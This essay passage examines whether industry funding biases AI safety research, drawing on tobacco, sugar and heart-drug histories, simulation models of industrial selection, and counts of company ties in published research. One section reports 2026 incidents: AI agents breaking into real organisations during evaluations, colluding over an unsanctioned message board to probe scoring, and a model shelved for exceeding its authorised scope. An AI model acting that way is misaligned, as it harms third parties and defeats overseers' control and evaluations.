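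Givelber (2005) explains the legal reasoning in *Pure Smoke*. A company was not at fault for failing to sell a safer cigarette as long as nobody could make one. Once a company had a safer cigarette, every smoker who had fallen ill could ask why it had not come sooner. The companies also could not advertise the improvement properly, because calling the new cigarette safer would have contradicted their continued denial that ordinary cigarettes caused disease.

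The case is easy to overstate. Results from mouse skin may not apply to human lungs, and Givelber doubts that the lawyers' advice made cigarettes more dangerous than they would otherwise have been. By the time lawyers took control of the research, it was reasonably clear that no safe cigarette was coming, and few smokers were likely to want the less toxic ones. Fear of lawsuits did not stop R.J. Reynolds from developing Premier, which heated tobacco instead of burning it. Health groups opposed Premier, and the American Medical Association led an effort to have it regulated as a drug.

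AI companies mostly don't have Liggett's problem, which was that selling a safer product could be taken as an admission that its existing ones were dangerous. A developer that has always said its models have faults admits nothing new by releasing a better one. But a company that had assured its customers, or a court, that a model was safe would have Liggett's reason to be wary of research showing how to make it safer.

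### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 Philip Morris International had a new product, a tobacco-heating device called IQOS, that it could promote as a less harmful replacement for cigarettes. Cigarette makers had no such product in the 1960s. Soon after launching IQOS, the company pledged $80 million a year for 12 years to a new research body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The sum was about 1% of the company's profits, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. When an interviewer asked the foundation's president, Derek Yach, whether the money created a conflict of interest, he replied that he saw it more as a "confluence of interest", since both sides wanted to reduce tobacco's damage to public health.

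Defenders of AI safety funding say something similar, so the foundation's record is a useful test. Its agreement with Philip Morris International made the funding conditional on research into tobacco harm reduction, which means moving smokers to less harmful nicotine products. The terms did not cover research on other ways to reduce smoking. In 2020 the two parties revised the agreement, changing its promise that the foundation would be "free from influence" to "free from improper influence".

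*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* followed the foundation for four years, compared its papers with seven kinds of research that help a company without threatening it, and found examples of all seven. One survey asked smokers whether they smoked after meals or with coffee, but not about the influence of advertising or packaging. Another paper described tobacco taxes as regressive. One journal published nine articles by the foundation's staff and grantees while its editor-in-chief had financial links to the foundation, and the publisher later attached a notice of concern to all nine.

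*Heated tobacco products* reports that the World Health Organization and the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada refused to work with the foundation. Philip Morris International cut its yearly payment to $45 million in 2020 and $17.5 million in 2022, then ended the agreement in 2023 with a final grant. The company had paid $407 million in total, less than half of what it had pledged. The foundation changed its name the next year, and Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* says that it is now funded mainly by investments bought with the company's money. The foundation had $115.4 million in assets at the end of 2025. It says it no longer accepts tobacco money, although its bylaws do not forbid it.

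Much of this account comes from one research group at the University of Bath, which regards the foundation as a lobbying body. A paper that suits its sponsor may still be right, and heated tobacco could be less harmful than cigarettes, as its maker claims. But the public terms of the agreement are direct evidence that the sponsor set the subject.

The harmless cigarette argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its advocates usually draw. A company that profits from a remedy has a reason to fund research on that remedy. It has much less reason to fund research on remedies it can't sell, or on whether its own works as well as it claims. ARM Fund expects AI companies to prefer solutions that improve their finances over those that are best for the world. A developer might pay for work on making its next model more obedient but show little interest in whether anyone should train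 that model at all. This would be agenda bias even if the research in the field were sincere and useful.

One difference still favours the AI companies. Philip Morris International was promoting a replacement while it continued to sell cigarettes, whereas an AI company that makes its main model safer improves the product most of its customers use.

### Company leaders say the danger is real

Cigarette makers denied for decades that smoking caused disease. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all publicly discussed the possibility that AI could threaten human existence, as ARM Fund acknowledges. A company whose chief executive has warned of disaster will find it awkward to tell a court or legislature that AI poses no serious danger.

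However, a company can easily express concern about its product and keep selling it. Tobacco companies professed concern in the 1954 Frank Statement. By 2005 Philip Morris USA had gone further, saying on its website that smoking causes lung cancer and that "there is no safe cigarette", but it still sold cigarettes. When 123 health groups asked Philip Morris International in 2017 to stop making cigarettes if it really wanted a smoke-free future, the company answered that its customers would just switch to other brands.

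People who build AI while fearing it often justify carrying on in much the same way, by saying that less careful rivals would take their place. That may be a good reason in either industry, but it means a leader can fully admit the danger and still run the company almost exactly as someone who denied it would.

The timing of the admissions does support treating AI differently, because an unforced admission is better evidence that the speaker believes it. Philip Morris admitted that smoking was harmful after scientists had established the harm and courts had forced the industry to release its files. Some AI leaders voiced their fears before they had a product to sell, and well before anyone could have proved them right.

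A more common objection is that alarm is good for business. Saying that a technology could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may notice the power more than the danger. A warning may even be more persuasive than a promise, because people distrust salesmen who make grand promises, while someone describing a danger sounds sober. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies use talk of future dangers as a political strategy.

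Alarm can also produce rules that suit the companies calling for them. If a government required costly tests before anyone could release a powerful model, the largest developers could pay for them, but a small rival might not be able to. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, and ARM Fund lists it among AI companies' incentives.

Most of the people who warn about the dangers of AI probably believe what they say, which answers the cruder accusation that AI safety is a deliberate lie to attract investment. But a company can still benefit from promoting people who sincerely hold views that suit it, which is how industrial selection works.

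Another answer is that if critics treat both alarm and reassurance as advertising, nothing a company says could count in its favour. ARM Fund also suspects that AI companies may downplay catastrophic risks, or overrate their ability to control them, to promote their products. The two suspicions are compatible only if they apply to different statements. For example, a company might exaggerate what AI in general will be able to do in ten years while understating what its own model could do wrong today. Someone could check this by comparing a chief executive's speeches with the safety reports on the company's current products, and a company that was equally frank in both would be hard to accuse of advertising.

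Even if alarm about AI helps the companies, the dangers may be real. A firm that sells smoke detectors benefits from the fear of fire, which gives its customers a reason to look for independent evidence of the risk, but not to dismiss it.

### The people in charge would share the harm

A tobacco executive could protect himself from his company's products by not smoking. If an AI system caused a catastrophe on the scale some researchers fear, the developers' own staff and their families would be among the victims. On this view, self-interest alone should make AI companies want to know the truth about the risk.

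The story of Liggett's safer cigarette suggests caution about assuming that people exposed to a harm will put reducing it ahead of their company's interests. Joseph Greer, the lawyer who advised against selling the cigarette, was himself a smoker and died of lung cancer in 1985. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported this from a court filing that outlined the testimony of Greer's friend Meyer. According to the filing, Liggett's defence lawyers and other tobacco companies had pressed Greer to abandon the project.

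Greer's case is only a partial match because he could have protected himself by giving up smoking, whatever Liggett sold, while nobody could escape a global disaster. The case shows that personal exposure doesn't guarantee caution, but it doesn't show how cautious people would be about a danger they couldn't escape.

Better reasons to doubt the argument come from the size of the rewards. Suppose the founder of an AI company believes that a project has a 2% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise make him enormously rich. He might accept that risk for himself, but several billion other people would run it without the reward and without having agreed to it. Sharing the danger gives him a reason to consider the risk to his own life, but not to give proper weight to the risk to theirs.

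Now suppose he also thinks his rivals will create nearly the same danger without him. If he stopped, he would give up the whole reward and be only slightly safer. He may even think he is safer if he continues, because he trusts himself more than he trusts them. A sincere fear of catastrophe can then lead him to build faster.

The argument also covers only the harms that company leaders would share. They are unlikely to be jailed because of a faulty risk score or refused a job by a biased hiring system. So even if the argument holds for research on catastrophes, it gives no reason to trust company funding of AI ethics research.

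### Publishing findings against the company's interest

If AI companies regularly publish research that hurts them, that is better evidence of their motives than anything their leaders say. The tobacco company Liggett set a low standard for comparison. According to the Committee on Government Reform and Oversight, Liggett's lawyers censored a warning to doctors about health risks because it could "knock the props from under us" in future lawsuits. They also reviewed research, including other companies' work, to make sure it would not "ricochet to our detriment". Wakeham of Philip Morris later testified about a "gentleman's agreement" among the manufacturers not to do biological research in their own laboratories.

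AI companies' record in 2026 looks much better in some cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured safety evaluations, some of which dated to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anadolu Agency reported this in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Press coverage followed Anthropic's announcement instead of prompting it, and the admission exposed the company to lawsuits and official scrutiny. How prompt the disclosure was depends on when Anthropic learned of the breaches, not when they happened.

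The attack on Hugging Face is a more complicated case. OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The attack was already public by then, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own role, which investigators might have discovered anyway.

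The detail OpenAI allowed to be published is more impressive than the admission itself. Its report appeared on 26 August along with reports by METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. A company that cared only about its reputation would have had little reason to help outsiders publish so much detail, although what evaluators may publish also depends on their contracts.

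Other cases from the same year reflect less well on the companies. Google confirmed an incident only after press reports about it, and OpenAI delayed disclosing one involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A delay can be innocent, since a company needs time to establish what happened and may want to warn the victim first. But a confirmation that follows press reports is not evidence that a company is willing to disclose incidents, since it shows at most that the company would not deny something already public.

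Outsiders cannot calculate a rate of disclosure from these incidents. They can list what the companies have announced and what journalists have found, but they have no counterpart to the FDA's record of drug trials to show what remains undisclosed. A company that has made a few impressive disclosures may therefore be generally open, or it may be publishing the incidents that were likely to come out and withholding others.

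It is also uncertain how far such a finding goes against a company's interest. If alarming findings make a company's AI look powerful, then a report that its agents organised themselves and broke into a well-defended platform also promotes those agents. Legal exposure makes promotion an unlikely motive for disclosing a crime against a named victim. It is a more plausible motive for publishing a laboratory study in which a company's model deceives an imaginary employer, because there is no real victim who could sue.

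Tobacco money also did not suppress every unwelcome result. Some of the Council for Tobacco Research's grantees reported links between smoking and disease. A sponsor can tolerate occasional bad news if it makes the rest of the research more credible. The AI companies' disclosures are stronger evidence of openness, because the companies were reporting on their own conduct, while the council only left its grantees alone. But the disclosures only show how particular companies handled particular incidents, and a company that was open in July may be less open when more money is at stake.

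### Repairing a product and withdrawing it

The motive argument works best for research that improves what a company sells. If a study shows why a model ignores instructions and how to prevent it, the developer can use the findings to improve its product, so it has good reason to want them to be right. The same is true of much work on reliability, privacy and resistance to attack.

The case that AI safety funding is different is much weaker for findings that would justify delaying or withdrawing a model. Suppose researchers discover that a popular model could help a terrorist and that nobody knows how to remove the ability without ruining the model. The developer gains only the chance to avoid a disaster whose victims would mostly be other people. Liggett paid for the same kind of research for more than twenty years but lost enthusiasm when the results threatened the rest of its business.

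AI companies do not always release what they have built. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and few businesses would want it in their systems. OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to shelve the model, so the case does not show which it would have put first if they had conflicted.

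A harder test of this argument would be a model that does what its customers ask but endangers other people. Evidence of that danger would help regulators and competitors more than the developer, as would research on whether companies can keep their safety promises or whether the whole industry should slow down. ARM Fund wants some safety researchers to work on such questions outside the major companies, where they may be more comfortable saying that a company is acting irresponsibly.

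## Whether honest researchers can produce a misleading literature

When critics say company money has distorted a field, defenders often answer that the field's researchers are honest. McAllister defended the Council for Tobacco Research partly by pointing to the standing of its scientific advisers. This answer is somewhat persuasive in AI safety, because many researchers were worried about AI before any company offered to pay them.

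But it assumes that a sponsor can mislead people only by getting a scientist to do something wrong. Philosophers of science have challenged that assumption, using a disaster in heart medicine and simple computer models.

### The anti-arrhythmic drugs

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce frequent extra beats. Many cardiologists inferred that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would save lives, while others were sceptical. Researchers could test such a drug quickly, in a few patients, by counting extra beats before and after treatment. Or they could give some patients the drug and others a placebo, and wait to see how many in each group died.

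Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) write in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* that the industry funded the first kind of study and not the second. The results were accurate, since the drugs did suppress the extra beats. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that this money often helped the scientists who received it become prominent in their field.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US government's heart institute sponsored, counted deaths instead of extra heartbeats. Its investigators gave the drugs to heart attack survivors, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats went away to the drug or a placebo. In 1989 they stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of those on placebo, even though the drugs had suppressed their extra beats as intended. Doctors had already been prescribing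 such drugs widely, and *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) puts the death toll in the thousands.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the companies' money. Doctors with no company funding also believed that suppressing the extra beats was good for patients, and a field can adopt a bad surrogate without a sponsor's help. But the funding helped produce more evidence about suppressing the beats while few people were collecting evidence on whether doing so helped patients.

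### Industrial selection

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017) used the drugs case to introduce a more general idea, industrial selection. A sponsor doesn't need to change what any scientist does, because it can find and fund scientists whose methods already tend to produce results it likes.

They adapted a computer model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman to test whether selection alone could mislead a whole field. In Zollman's model, scientists choose repeatedly between two treatments, one of which is better. Each scientist tries the treatment that looks better so far, then revises that opinion using their own results and their colleagues'.

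Holman and Bruner made three changes to the model. In their version, scientists use different methods, some of which make a treatment look better than it is and some worse. Scientists also differ in how much research they produce, and the sponsor's money increases the output of anyone who receives it. Finally, scientists leave the field and new ones enter, and the more productive scientists train more of the newcomers in their own methods. The sponsor funds everyone whose method favours its product by more than a set margin.

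The model simulated communities of 20 scientists, in which the better treatment worked 50% of the time and the other 45%. The sponsor's money drew the communities away from the better treatment, and the effect was larger when the scientists' methods varied more. No scientist in the model misreports a result or changes a method to please the sponsor. All the scientists learn from the published results, but a growing share of those results comes from methods that favor the sponsor's product.

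The sponsor benefits from features of science that people usually admire. Philosophers often recommend a variety of methods because scientists who work differently can catch one another's mistakes, but variety also gives a sponsor more methods to choose from. Rewarding productive scientists has a similar drawback. When Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model that gave grants on merit, the bias got worse because the sponsored scientists had produced more work. The public funder helped only if it ignored the sponsored work when judging applicants. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that a real funder could do this only if it knew which work a company had paid for.

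They also object that the sponsor in the model knows from the start which answer each scientist's method tends to favor, which no real company could know. So they built a version in which the sponsor has to learn this. It funds some of 100 scientists and becomes more likely to fund again those whose results it liked. After 400 rounds, the sponsor could still disrupt the scientists' agreement on the truth, and if their methods varied enough, it could lead them to the wrong answer. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made it harder for the sponsor to mislead them. The scientists then usually reached the right answer, though more slowly, and in some runs they never fully agreed.

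Scientists in this second model do research only when someone funds them, so a company that is the only funder decides whose results exist. Few real fields have a single funder, so the runs with two funders are more realistic. The company had less power in those runs.

The idea of industrial selection changes the reading of a dispute about sugar. O'Connor and Weatherall (2019), in *How powerful interests use science to sway public opinion*, recount how the Sugar Research Foundation paid Harvard doctors in the 1960s for a literature review that played down sugar as a cause of heart disease and emphasised fat. When researchers revealed this in 2016, the press treated it as a conspiracy. But the doctors had already blamed fat in influential research, according to the version of the essay in Zocalo Public Square. Their earlier work is a good defence against the charge that they sold their conclusions,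 but not against the charge that the industry chose them for those conclusions, because industrial selection works only on people who already hold such views.

The leading scientist on the other side, John Yudkin, received money from the dairy and egg industries, which had their own reasons to want people to blame sugar. Opposing sponsors' influence may partly cancel out, as it sometimes does with makers of rival drugs, but only if the sponsors have similar amounts to spend and the scientists they fund are equally persuasive.

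### Publicising other people's results

A company may be able to mislead the public without paying for any research. Weatherall and colleagues added policy makers and a propagandist to Zollman's model. The policy makers start out sceptical that a new treatment is better than the old one. They do no research, but they follow some of the scientists and revise their opinions based on the results they read. The propagandist, who wants them to prefer the old treatment, reads all the scientists' results and passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing. Unlike selective publication, it works even when scientists publish all their results.

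The new treatment is slightly better, and the comparison covers only runs in which all the scientists became almost certain of that. In many of these runs, the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. They reasoned correctly from genuine results, but the propagandist had given them an unrepresentative set.

The propagandist did best when the difference between the treatments was small and each study had few subjects, since small studies more often point the wrong way by chance. A larger scientific community could give the propagandist more misleading results to pass on if policy makers still followed the same number of scientists. A long debate could also help the propagandist by allowing more time to find such results.

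In a second version, the propagandist runs studies and hides those with unwelcome results. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and the propagandist can afford to treat 1,000 patients. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly show that the treatment works more than half the time. But if the propagandist counts each patient as a separate study and publishes only the failures, readers will see about 450 studies in which the treatment never worked.

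No journal would publish 450 studies of one patient each, but the same logic applies to studies of realistic sizes. Weatherall and colleagues found that selective sharing was often the better strategy for a company. It costs less than doing research, and readers can't dismiss the results as company science. They also found that reporters can unintentionally slow the public's learning by matching every study on one side with a study on the other. This may have happened with passive smoking, which most of the articles in Kennedy and Bero's sample presented as controversial.

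The policy makers in the model treat the propagandist's results like any others and never ask why they all point the same way. A real official who knew that a company had picked the studies could give them less weight or ask to see the others. Weatherall and colleagues suggest both discounting such evidence and following more scientists, but two of them found in other work that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources leave people permanently divided.

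### How 100 honest studies can mislead

Small studies can miss a real risk by chance. Suppose a product raises the risk of some adverse event from 10% to 12%, and 100 research teams each compare 200 people who use the product with 200 who don't. Each team will see, on average, 24 events among the users and 20 among the others. Chance can easily erase or reverse a difference of four people, so about 29 of the 100 studies will find no excess among the users.

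The company now publicises those 29 and says nothing about the other 71. A careful reader who combines the 29 to get a more reliable answer will be misled further.

| Studies the reader combines | People in each group | Events among users | Events among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20,000 | 12% | 10% |
| Only the 29 with no excess | 5,800 | about 10% | about 11.7% |

The product now seems to protect people, and the difference passes the usual test of statistical significance. Every number in the 29 studies is correct. None of the teams needs to have met anyone from the company, so all of them could truthfully declare no conflict of interest.

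If each study had 2,000 people per group, only about two in 100 would find no excess. Studies of that size are expensive, but fewer would be needed. Ten of them would involve as many people as the 100 small studies, 40,000 in total. The chance that any of the ten would miss the excess is only about one in five, so the company would usually have nothing to publicise.

Larger studies would not have helped with the anti-arrhythmic drugs. A company could have counted extra heartbeats in 100,000 patients and measured very precisely how much the drugs suppressed them. A bigger sample reduces errors due to chance, but not errors from measuring the wrong thing.

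### Distraction research

Sound research can also mislead people by drawing their attention away from more important causes of a problem. The main example in *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) is Coca-Cola's funding of exercise research. Evidence linking sugary drinks to weight gain had become too strong for the company to deny outright. Some of its funding went to the Global Energy Balance Network, which promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight. In a 2017 report on Coca-Cola's influence, the Union of Concerned Scientists did not accuse the company of fraud or call the research inaccurate.

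An example adapted from theirs shows why true findings about exercise could change what people believe about sugary drinks. A reader thinks that 80% of populations drink a lot of sugary drinks, that 80% get little exercise, and that neither habit makes the other more likely. She also has a rough idea of how likely obesity is to rise in each kind of population. Then she reads convincing new research showing that lack of exercise is a stronger cause of obesity than she had thought.

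| Kind of population | Share of all populations | Chance that obesity rises, before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither habit | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Little exercise only | 16% | 80% | 90% |
| Sugary drinks only | 16% | 80% | 50% |
| Both habits | 64% | 90% | 95% |

The research did not mention drinks, but her estimate for drinks alone has fallen from 80% to 50%. She had no reason to change her overall estimate that obesity is rising in 83.6% of populations, so if lack of exercise explains more of that total, something else has to explain less.

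Her reasoning is valid, and it might bring her closer to the truth if she had overestimated the effect of drinks at first. But in the example, she has no direct evidence about drinks. If she had also read equally good research on drinks, she would have had to change some other estimate instead. Distraction therefore works best when readers hear much more about one cause than the other, which a company can arrange by paying for research and publicity about the cause it prefers.

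Exercise research is worth doing whoever pays for it, so nobody can identify distraction research by looking for flaws in a paper. Research counts as distraction because of the sponsor's reason for funding it, which outsiders usually have to infer from what the company funds and promotes.

### What the models can establish

The models show that a literature can mislead even if everyone who wrote it is honest. They cannot show how often this happens, or that it has happened in any particular field. No one measured the margin by which the sponsor chooses its scientists, or the boost its money gives them, in a real industry, and different values would give a stronger effect or none.

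In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Rubin and Šešelja discuss how far such models should guide policy. Rubin presents Holman and Bruner's model as a useful counterexample to the idea that industry money corrupts science by corrupting researchers. If policy makers accept that idea, they will rely on ethics training and conflict of interest statements and overlook the scientists whom industry did not need to corrupt.

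Dunja Šešelja is more cautious about such models. She compares them with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people's preferences about their immediate neighbours are enough to divide a whole town. Schelling's result holds under many assumptions, but real towns may be segregated because of institutional racism, which he left out. A model of industrial selection likewise leaves out other reasons why a field might favour a product, including that the product may be good. Šešelja thinks such models can suggest hypotheses, but that researchers should test them against data before relying on them.

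Weatherall and colleagues argue that their own model shows more than what is possible, because historians have documented tobacco companies doing much the same as the model's propagandist. That is reasonable for tobacco, where the documents show what the companies did and the model helps explain why it could have worked. There is no comparable set of documents for AI safety, so the models show only what is possible there.

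### Industrial selection in AI safety research

Counting extra heartbeats was quick and cheap, and it gave researchers a number to report. In AI safety the nearest equivalent may be testing a model on a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how often it refuses. The figure is useful to a company, which can usually improve it with more training. But a model could refuse every request in the test and still behave badly during a long task, or when its inputs suggest that it is not being monitored. Researchers who study those problems need more time and may have no single figure to report.

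A company might prefer the first kind of research simply because it helps with the next product. The form of its support can also favor some methods unintentionally. For instance, Thinking Machines Lab's platform credits are valuable to someone who trains and tests models but of little use to a theorist. If the researcher who trains models then publishes more, attracts more students and sits on more committees, the field could come to resemble the one in Holman and Bruner's model.

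Other features of the model fit AI safety less well. In the model, all the scientists are trying to answer one question, and the sponsor knows which answer it wants. AI safety researchers have no agreed outcome to measure, and it is often unclear which finding would suit a company. A company could still favour subjects and methods it finds useful, so selection seems more likely to cause agenda bias than to lead the whole field to one wrong answer.

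AI safety also has several kinds of funder, including governments, charities and rival companies. This should weaken selection by any one of them, though how much depends on how the others choose whom to fund. A charity that judges applicants by their publications, or by their experience with the largest models, could end up backing people the companies had already helped.

Funders outside the industry have preferences too. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* argues that the Mellon Foundation, the dominant funder of the humanities in the United States, steers scholars towards research on social justice. It also argues that most philosophical work on AI is critical because critical papers are easier to publish, and that a few enthusiasts with company money therefore make the literature more balanced. Its author has not taken company money but defends some conclusions that AI companies would like,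 and offers examples rather than a count. The argument is about philosophers, mostly in AI ethics, and doesn't establish anything about AI safety research. But research paid for by other funders may not provide a neutral comparison for measuring industrial selection in any field.

Defenders of AI safety research also point out that many of its researchers chose the subject before companies had much money to spend on it. This is good evidence that the money did not create their concern, but weaker evidence against industrial selection, because the scientists in Holman and Bruner's model also chose their methods before the sponsor arrived. Industrial selection depends on whose work grew once the money came and whom the next generation learned from. Many safety researchers are company employees, whose managers can direct their work. The model fits them poorly because it assumes that the sponsor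 leaves scientists alone.

Selective sharing can mislead even when every result shared is accurate. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2% of the tasks it is given. A team that runs 50 tasks has about a 36% chance of never seeing it, and a company could truthfully quote only the teams that saw nothing. With 500 tasks, the chance of missing it is less than one in 20,000. Running a model another 450 times is usually much cheaper than recruiting thousands of patients, so AI researchers have less excuse for small studies than medical researchers do. But running more tasks would not reveal a fault that appears only in situations the test leaves out.

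Some critics see research on the risk of human extinction as a distraction. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* suggests that AI companies might fund research on other threats, such as nuclear weapons or pandemics, and says they do fund research on existential risk from AI itself. Only research on the other threats would be distraction research in the sense used here. A future AI catastrophe is not an alternative explanation for a biased hiring system in use today, so learning about one gives no reason to doubt the other. The two may still compete for legislators' and journalists' attention, but that is a different mechanism and needs separate evidence.

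A closer parallel to the exercise research would be work that attributes the harms of AI to its users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies have already used this approach, mainly in research on social media. An AI company could fund studies of how loneliness leads people to depend on chatbots, while hardly anyone studied whether the chatbots' design encouraged that dependence. The loneliness studies could be entirely sound even if design were also a cause.

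To find out whether industrial selection has happened in AI safety, someone would need to know what methods researchers used before they first received company support. They would also need the companies' lists of unsuccessful applicants, so that they could compare supported researchers with similar applicants who were turned down and follow both groups for years to see whose methods spread.

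## What has been measured about company money in AI and technology research

The records that would reveal industrial selection in AI safety are mostly private. Researchers have instead used published papers to measure who writes the research, who funds it and how often others cite it. The most detailed count is of research on social media, not AI.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for company ties among scientists who publish on social media in leading journals. Two of the four researchers, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Cailin O'Connor, had written *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* a few months earlier, so they already expected to find such ties.

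### Ties among authors

The researchers used OpenAlex, a public database of scholarly work, to find research articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They found 295 articles by 1,210 authors and searched for each author's ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn) and X. A tie could be funding, employment, or a paper written with a company employee. They checked every funding and employment tie against a second source.

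They called a tie disclosable if it fell within the period covered by the journal's competing-interest rules: three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. They counted a paper as tied if at least one author had a disclosable tie.

| What the articles and the wider search revealed | Share of the 295 papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% | 5% to 12% |
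| A declared competing interest | 13% | 10% to 17% |
| A tie that a reader could find anywhere in the article | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| A disclosable tie from any source | 49% | 43% to 55% |

About half the papers (49%) had a disclosable tie, and 29% of all papers had one that a reader could not have learned of from the article. Of the 227 papers with a declaration of no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

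Bak-Coleman told *Science* that journals should audit all the social media research they have published, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). He wanted corrections where an undisclosed conflict had breached the journal's criteria. His proposal does not establish how many of the undisclosed ties breached them.

The 49% covers several kinds of ties to companies, so it is not the share of papers that companies paid for. Past collaboration was the most common tie, followed by funding, and employment was rare. An academic who wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher four years ago may never have received any money from Microsoft. The 49% also includes papers by the companies' own staff, which disclose the tie in the list of authors, such as the studies of the 2020 US election that Meta employees wrote with academics.

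Counting a paper as tied when even one author has a tie also raises the total, so half the papers can be tied although only 21% of the authors were. If teams of four formed at random from such a population, about 60% of them would include someone with a tie.

The ties were more common among prominent authors. Those with three or more papers in the set were likely to have one, and those with six or more almost always did. This is probably partly because scientists who write more papers have more co-authors, and so more chances to have worked with a company employee. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also added up each author's years of funding or collaboration with each company, and found that the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. But most authors had no ties, so the top 10% includes roughly half of those who did.

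The study probably missed many ties. When the researchers compared public sources with journal editors' CVs, the public sources revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The researchers also could not see most consulting work, shareholdings or unrestricted gifts. But much of the missing funding may have gone to people they had already counted.

The researchers have not released their data because readers could identify individuals in it, so outsiders cannot check how relevant a particular tie was to a particular paper. Their own disclosure is unusually full, and includes conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for and Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two of them belong.

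### Editors and reviewers

An editor decides whether a journal publishes a paper, usually after anonymous review. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had a company tie, compared with 21% of authors. The researchers searched the editors' CVs but not the authors', which may explain part of the difference.

Editors with recent company ties handled 35% of these papers, and none of the published articles mentioned the ties. Of the papers these editors handled, 11% were by a recent or current co-author of the editor. The researchers found no editor without company ties who had handled such a paper, but the 11% amounts to only about six papers.

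Some journals name reviewers who agree to it. Of 82 named reviewers, about 30% had recent company ties, which they may have disclosed privately to the editor. The researchers estimated that about 80% of the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers, assuming that two anonymous reviewers assessed each paper and had ties at the same rate. Reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical. The estimate also doesn't measure whether contact with companies affected the papers. A reviewer who once had a Google grant may have had no effect on the paper, or may have been its harshest critic.

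### The difference in topics

To look for agenda bias, the researchers sorted the papers into five groups according to the earlier work each paper cited. If ties were unrelated to topic, about 49% of the papers in each group would have had one. The share was close to that in research on mental health, social networks and political behaviour. It was higher in research on why people share misinformation, and lower in research on what the researchers call platform dynamics.

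They consider this consistent with companies shifting attention from their products to their users, much as Coca-Cola's exercise research drew attention away from sugary drinks. A company might well prefer a study of why users share false headlines to a study of how its platform spreads them. But research on mental health could also damage social media companies, and ties were about as common in that research as in the whole set.

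The label "platform dynamics" can also mislead, because the abstracts in that group stood out for words about the structure and dynamics of networks, which is not the same as research on a company's algorithm or design. The authors write that industry underfunds this research, but the ties they counted were more often collaborations than grants. The groups are small, with between 31 and 82 papers each.

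Even if the difference in topics is real, it may predate any company money. Companies under pressure over false news had reason to support psychologists who were already studying it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether ties changed what scientists studied or companies chose scientists whose interests already suited them. They also did not test whether tied papers reached more favourable findings than untied papers on the same topic, so the study does not measure sponsorship bias in results or conclusions. It is good evidence of poor disclosure and weaker evidence of agenda bias.

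Papers with company ties received about twice as much attention as the rest, from other scientists and in the press, policy documents and social media. Companies may have publicised them, or the authors may have had better data. If the tied papers do lean towards the companies' interests, the extra attention would increase the effect of that bias.

### Citations to company-funded AI papers

The most direct evidence about money in AI research comes from *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), which examined 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. The study identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements, as recorded in the database Scopus. This method separates funding from employment and friendship better than most, though it misses any funding that authors did not mention.

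The term "Big Tech" in the paper's title is misleading. The paper gives Meta, Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent as examples, but it counts any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit. The share of conference papers with such a funder rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
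|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Other funders only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The median industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with other funding. Medians are the most useful figures here because a few heavily cited papers can pull up a mean.

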